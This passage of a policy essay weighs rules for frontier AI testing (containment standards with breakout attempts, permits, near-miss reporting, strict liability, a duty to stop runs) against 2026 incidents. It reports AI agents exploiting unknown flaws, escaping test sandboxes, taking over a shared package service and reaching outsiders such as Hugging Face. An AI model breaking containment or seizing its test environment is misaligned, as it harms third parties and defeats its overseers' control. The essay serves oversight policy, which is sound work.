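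For the higher levels, Stix and colleagues list ordinary information security precautions, including separated networks, expiring access tokens, audit logs and environments with no outside connection. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented the recent test failures. The argument is convincing for Irregular's open connection but less so for OpenAI, whose agents exploited unknown flaws. Even there, separate services and credentials for each workload would have limited the damage. AISI's network worked as its researchers intended, so a standard would have helped only if it restricted open internet access in tests without safeguards.

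Enforcement needs inspectors or auditors with security skills. Hatheway writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) that private companies own nearly 80% of global AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go to the private sector. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas warns of a "tokenocracy" in which only people with access to advanced chips can do the research needed to hold developers accountable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026). This shortage of computing power and experts outside industry is a bigger problem for measuring what a model can do than for inspecting its test environment, because an inspector can find out whether a sandbox is open to the internet without running the model.

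Standards based on hazard would also be fairer to small firms than a flat rule, because a start-up testing a modest model would have little to do. A small evaluator that handles the most dangerous models would have to meet the full requirements, but trying to break out of a sandbox before a run costs much less than the run.

Developers could evade the standard by dividing permissions among several agents so that each falls into a lower category. To prevent this, the law should treat agents that share a service as one system. OpenAI's roughly 1,200 agents effectively became one such system in July.

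### A permit for the test

Under a permit rule, a test could not begin until an authority approved it. Stix and colleagues looked for such rules in seven hazardous fields, concentrating on those in which accidents spread quickly and are hard to reverse. In the United States, a laboratory cannot possess Ebola virus until it has registered with the health department, filed plans for security, biosafety and incident response, and undergone a security assessment by the attorney general. A manufacturer needs an experimental use permit from the Environmental Protection Agency before testing a new pesticide. A company that wants to try a new chemical on a limited market must tell the agency the maximum quantity and how many people it could expose.

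They do not propose a similar permit for AI tests. They address their recommendations to companies, although they suggest that a government agency might one day need to veto some internal uses. Politicians have mostly proposed review before release. Lawfare reports that Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, called for developers to prove that models are safe before release, as drug companies do. Henrys reports, in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, that Senator Mark Warner proposed compulsory testing by the National Security Agency, also before release. A developer could follow either rule and still run an unsafe test months before release.

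Lawfare reports the common objection that licensing could stifle innovation and weaken American companies against Chinese ones, and adds that a process with unknown standards is unlikely to make anyone safer. Time is a more practical problem for individual tests. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to test models before a release, so a 30-day review would take ten to fifteen times as long as the testing itself. A developer would have to delay the release or run fewer tests.

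The rules on biological agents avoid much of this delay because the government approves the laboratory and its plans rather than each experiment. An AI regulator could likewise approve a test environment for a year and require the developer to apply again if it changed the network or gave agents new tools. This would cost less than a permit for every test, but a company could avoid reapplying by making many small changes and calling each one minor.

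Permits are also the rule most likely to push tests abroad. Irregular already works from Tel Aviv, and a developer can rent computers in another country within hours. A legislature can remove most of the incentive to move by regulating companies that sell in its territory, wherever they test, and by allowing release only if the developer followed the rules, as Kwon and Casper suggest. It still could not regulate a foreign laboratory that sells nothing in its territory, and its inspectors could not enter a foreign data centre without that country's consent.

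### Drug trials, experimental aircraft and nuclear sites

Regulators of medicines, aircraft and nuclear power all supervise dangerous work that takes place before a sale, or without one.

**Drug trials.** Before an American company gives a new drug to people, it sends the Food and Drug Administration its animal results, manufacturing details and trial plan. The company can start the trial after 30 days if an ethics committee has approved it and the agency has not ordered a hold. The first trials involve few people. If the company suspects that the drug caused an unexpected death, it has seven days to tell the agency.

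Starting small, as drug trials do, would suit AI tests. OpenAI could have run ten agents and read their transcripts before starting hundreds. The agency's power to order a hold would also be useful, because it applies during the trial and does not depend on a sale. The ethical basis of drug trials is harder to transfer, because trial participants have agreed to take part and the people at Hugging Face had not. A drug also stays chemically the same between the application and the trial, while a model may change weekly.

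**Experimental aircraft.** American flight-testing rules directly address the danger to bystanders. A pilot may test an aircraft only over open water or sparsely populated areas with light air traffic, and the aviation regulator sets operating limits for each experimental aircraft. Officials do not have to predict what will go wrong, because the rule keeps people out of the way in case the aircraft crashes. A containment standard for agents could use the same reasoning, but the internet has no equivalent of open water. Once an agent gets out, every connected computer is within reach, so the containment boundary has to provide the protection that distance provides for aircraft.

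Aviation also separates investigation from regulation, since the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines. Operators must immediately notify the board of accidents and of some dangerous failures in which nobody was hurt, such as a flight control malfunction. This separation would transfer easily to AI and would avoid having a government institute investigate its own test.

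**Nuclear sites.** The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, including those used for research, and keeps inspectors permanently at power plants. An operator may change its plant without approval only if a documented analysis shows that the change would raise the risk of an accident no more than minimally. AI developers already make similar judgements about whether a change to a model is "material", but under most current rules nobody outside the company sees the reasoning. Requiring developers to write down their analysis and keep it for inspectors would be a modest improvement.

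The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can station resident inspectors at power reactors because the United States has fewer than 100 in operation, all at known sites. AI test environments are harder to inspect this way because a developer can create one in minutes and delete it the same day. Permanent inspectors could work at the few largest AI companies, but they would have to follow the testing teams. The commission recovers most of its costs from the companies it regulates, and New York has adopted a similar arrangement for its new office.

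### Near misses and the people who report them

August, who audits AI systems, describes a university chatbot that was supposed to answer general questions but started opening students' personal records. The engineers noticed this in the logs and fixed it, but kept no official record because no rule required one. August wants a legal deadline for reporting incidents and independent audits that cover test environments, so that learning about such events does not depend on a company's goodwill. Thallam thinks Congress could plausibly set up a federal reporting system.

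A workable rule for frontier tests would require a report whenever an agent enters an outside system without permission or takes control of part of its own test environment, whether or not anyone is harmed. OpenAI would then have had to report the leaked credential in May and, after 5 July, the agents' takeover of the package service. An official who read the July report might have asked why the company was restarting the tests two days later. But the rule would not have required any official to read the report in time, so it might not have prevented anything.

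August writes that by late September OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents. No state office could read a report on each one. Developers could report an incident individually and promptly only if an agent had affected an outsider or defeated a security control, and summarise the rest every month.

Companies also have reason to fear that being candid will lead to fines and lawsuits. Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976 American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to send confidential reports of near misses to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

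An AI law could bar regulators from basing a fine on a promptly filed report, while punishing concealment heavily. Victims should keep their right to sue, since otherwise a company could escape a claim by filing a report. The protection should also cover individual engineers and contractors, because a contractor who notices an open connection is currently the person least likely to have whistleblower protection.

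CAISI could take NASA's role in the United States because it does not regulate companies and already works with developers. It would have to send reports about its own tests to another organization. Common Dreams adds that companies should hand over enough technical evidence for independent investigators to reconstruct an incident and see which safeguards failed.

A developer could evade the reporting rule by not looking for incidents. Anthropic found its earliest break-in only when it searched old records. The rule should therefore also require developers to search their logs soon after each high-risk test. This would make the rule more expensive to follow but might uncover break-ins months earlier.

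### Strict liability and insurance

Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove that the person who caused the harm was careless. American courts apply it to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. The law professor Gabriel Weil argued in 2024 that courts could also apply it to the training and deployment of advanced AI, and that legislators could require developers to carry insurance. Courts would enforce the rule after harm occurred, so the government would need no inspectors.

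Strict liability would have changed little in 2026, because victims would still have had to show a loss that the law compensates. A legislature could fix this by making the cost of responding to a break-in recoverable, or by setting a minimum payment for each unauthorised entry.

Insurance might work better as a form of inspection. An insurer that must pay for an escape would want to see the results of a breakout attempt before it sold a policy. Operators of American nuclear power plants must carry about $500 million of private insurance for each site, backed by a shared industry fund. But nuclear insurers have set prices for decades, while records of escaped agents go back only one year. High premiums would also hurt small evaluators more than OpenAI or Google.

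Companies could evade liability by having a subsidiary or contractor with few assets run risky tests. Making developers jointly liable for tests of their own models would prevent that. Strict liability also gives companies a reason to stay silent about accidents, and this problem is harder to solve. The victim of an escaped agent may not know whose it was, and OpenAI would have had less reason to call Hugging Face on 20 July if the call had made it automatically liable.

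### Power to stop a test

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government order a shutdown only after an incident, and it exempts structured testing. A power designed for tests would let an authority stop a run when it had evidence that containment had failed, much as the Food and Drug Administration can halt a drug trial.

The main limit on this power is officials' lack of information. In early July nobody in government knew that OpenAI's agents had taken over the package service, so nobody could have ordered a stop. An official who did know might still hesitate, since a mistaken order could delay a release and invite a lawsuit.

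The law could put the duty on the developer instead. Whenever an agent crossed a boundary or took control of part of the test environment, the developer would have to stop the run, and could not restart it until it had found how the agent did it and shown that the route was closed. The regulator would not need an official on call. It would check afterwards whether the developer had stopped, and could order a halt if the developer refused. Developers would lose testing time, sometimes to false alarms. They might respond by making their alarms less sensitive, so the law would have to define the events that require a stop independently of the developer's alarm settings.

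### The rules applied to the 2026 incidents

The table assumes that each rule was already in force with the better trigger described above. "Prevented" means that the agents would probably not have reached outsiders.

| Rule | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Irregular's tests | AISI's cyber ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing duties extended to tests | Applies; little effect unless OpenAI had promised strict containment | Applies to the developers; little effect | Does not apply, because AISI is not a developer |
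| Notice of high-risk tests | Applies; might have identified the attacker up to four days sooner | Applies; little effect, because the notice would have described a closed network | Applies only if it covers public bodies; would have revealed the open internet access |
| Containment standard with a breakout attempt | Applies; possibly prevented | Applies; probably prevented | Applies only if it covers public bodies; prevented if it barred open internet access |
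| Permit for the test environment | Applies; possibly prevented if the takeover had suspended the permit | Applies; prevented only if the authority required a breakout attempt | Applies only if it covers public bodies; possibly prevented |
| Near-miss reports and log searches | Applies from May; possibly prevented | Applies; probably shortened the delay in discovery | Applies only if it covers public bodies; would have added little to AISI's own report |
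| Strict liability and insurance | Applies; compensation afterwards, uncertain deterrence | Applies; compensation afterwards, and an insurer might have demanded a check | Applies if the state accepts liability; little measurable loss |
| Duty to stop, backed by a power to halt | Applies from May; probably prevented | Applies; no effect until somebody noticed | Applies only if it covers public bodies; little effect, as AISI stopped within an hour of noticing |

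These are judgements about what would have happened under different rules, and it is easy to design a rule for an incident whose cause is already known. Even so, the less burdensome rules do surprisingly well. Requiring a breakout attempt before each series of tests and a stop after a boundary failure would probably have prevented two of the three cases, without an official having to approve anything in advance. Requiring near-miss reports with log searches would have revealed more than any other rule.

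The containment standard and the duty to stop would also have to cover government testers; otherwise, they would not have applied to AISI's test. Legislators often exempt public bodies from rules written for companies, but doing so here would exclude some of the organisations that most often test frontier models without their safeguards.

A permit is no better than the containment standard it would depend on, and it takes more time. It may become worthwhile if models become so capable that one escape could cause a disaster, because a rule that relies on reports and penalties works only if society can recover from the first failure.

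### The remedies that companies support

OpenAI called in September for a mandatory national law with testing standards, independent audits and incident reporting. It also backs the FRONTIER Act's proposal to place outside evaluators inside frontier companies, and Anthropic and Microsoft have suggested similar ideas, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

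These proposals mostly concern who checks a company and what it must disclose. They do not specify how to build a sandbox, repair flaws in shared services or decide when a test can restart, which are the steps that failed at OpenAI. They also suit the companies proposing them, because a firm with a large legal department can afford audits and evaluators more easily than a new competitor can. In a September paper for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, Miranda Bogen and her co-authors warn of "regulatory moats" and of companies capturing the people who check them. They also note that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harm to civil rights.

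The companies still have a reasonable case. Their engineers change test environments constantly, so a rule that specified a sandbox design would soon be out of date, while an on-site evaluator could examine whatever the company was using at the time. OpenAI's August request to California also concerns tests directly.

If the embedded evaluators' remit included the test environment, they could enforce a containment standard better than a distant state office.

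Outside testers would also need some power over the test. Bogen, who once led work on responsible AI at Meta, said in September that they "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". After OpenAI's June alarm, for example, an outside tester without authority to stop the run could only have watched it continue.
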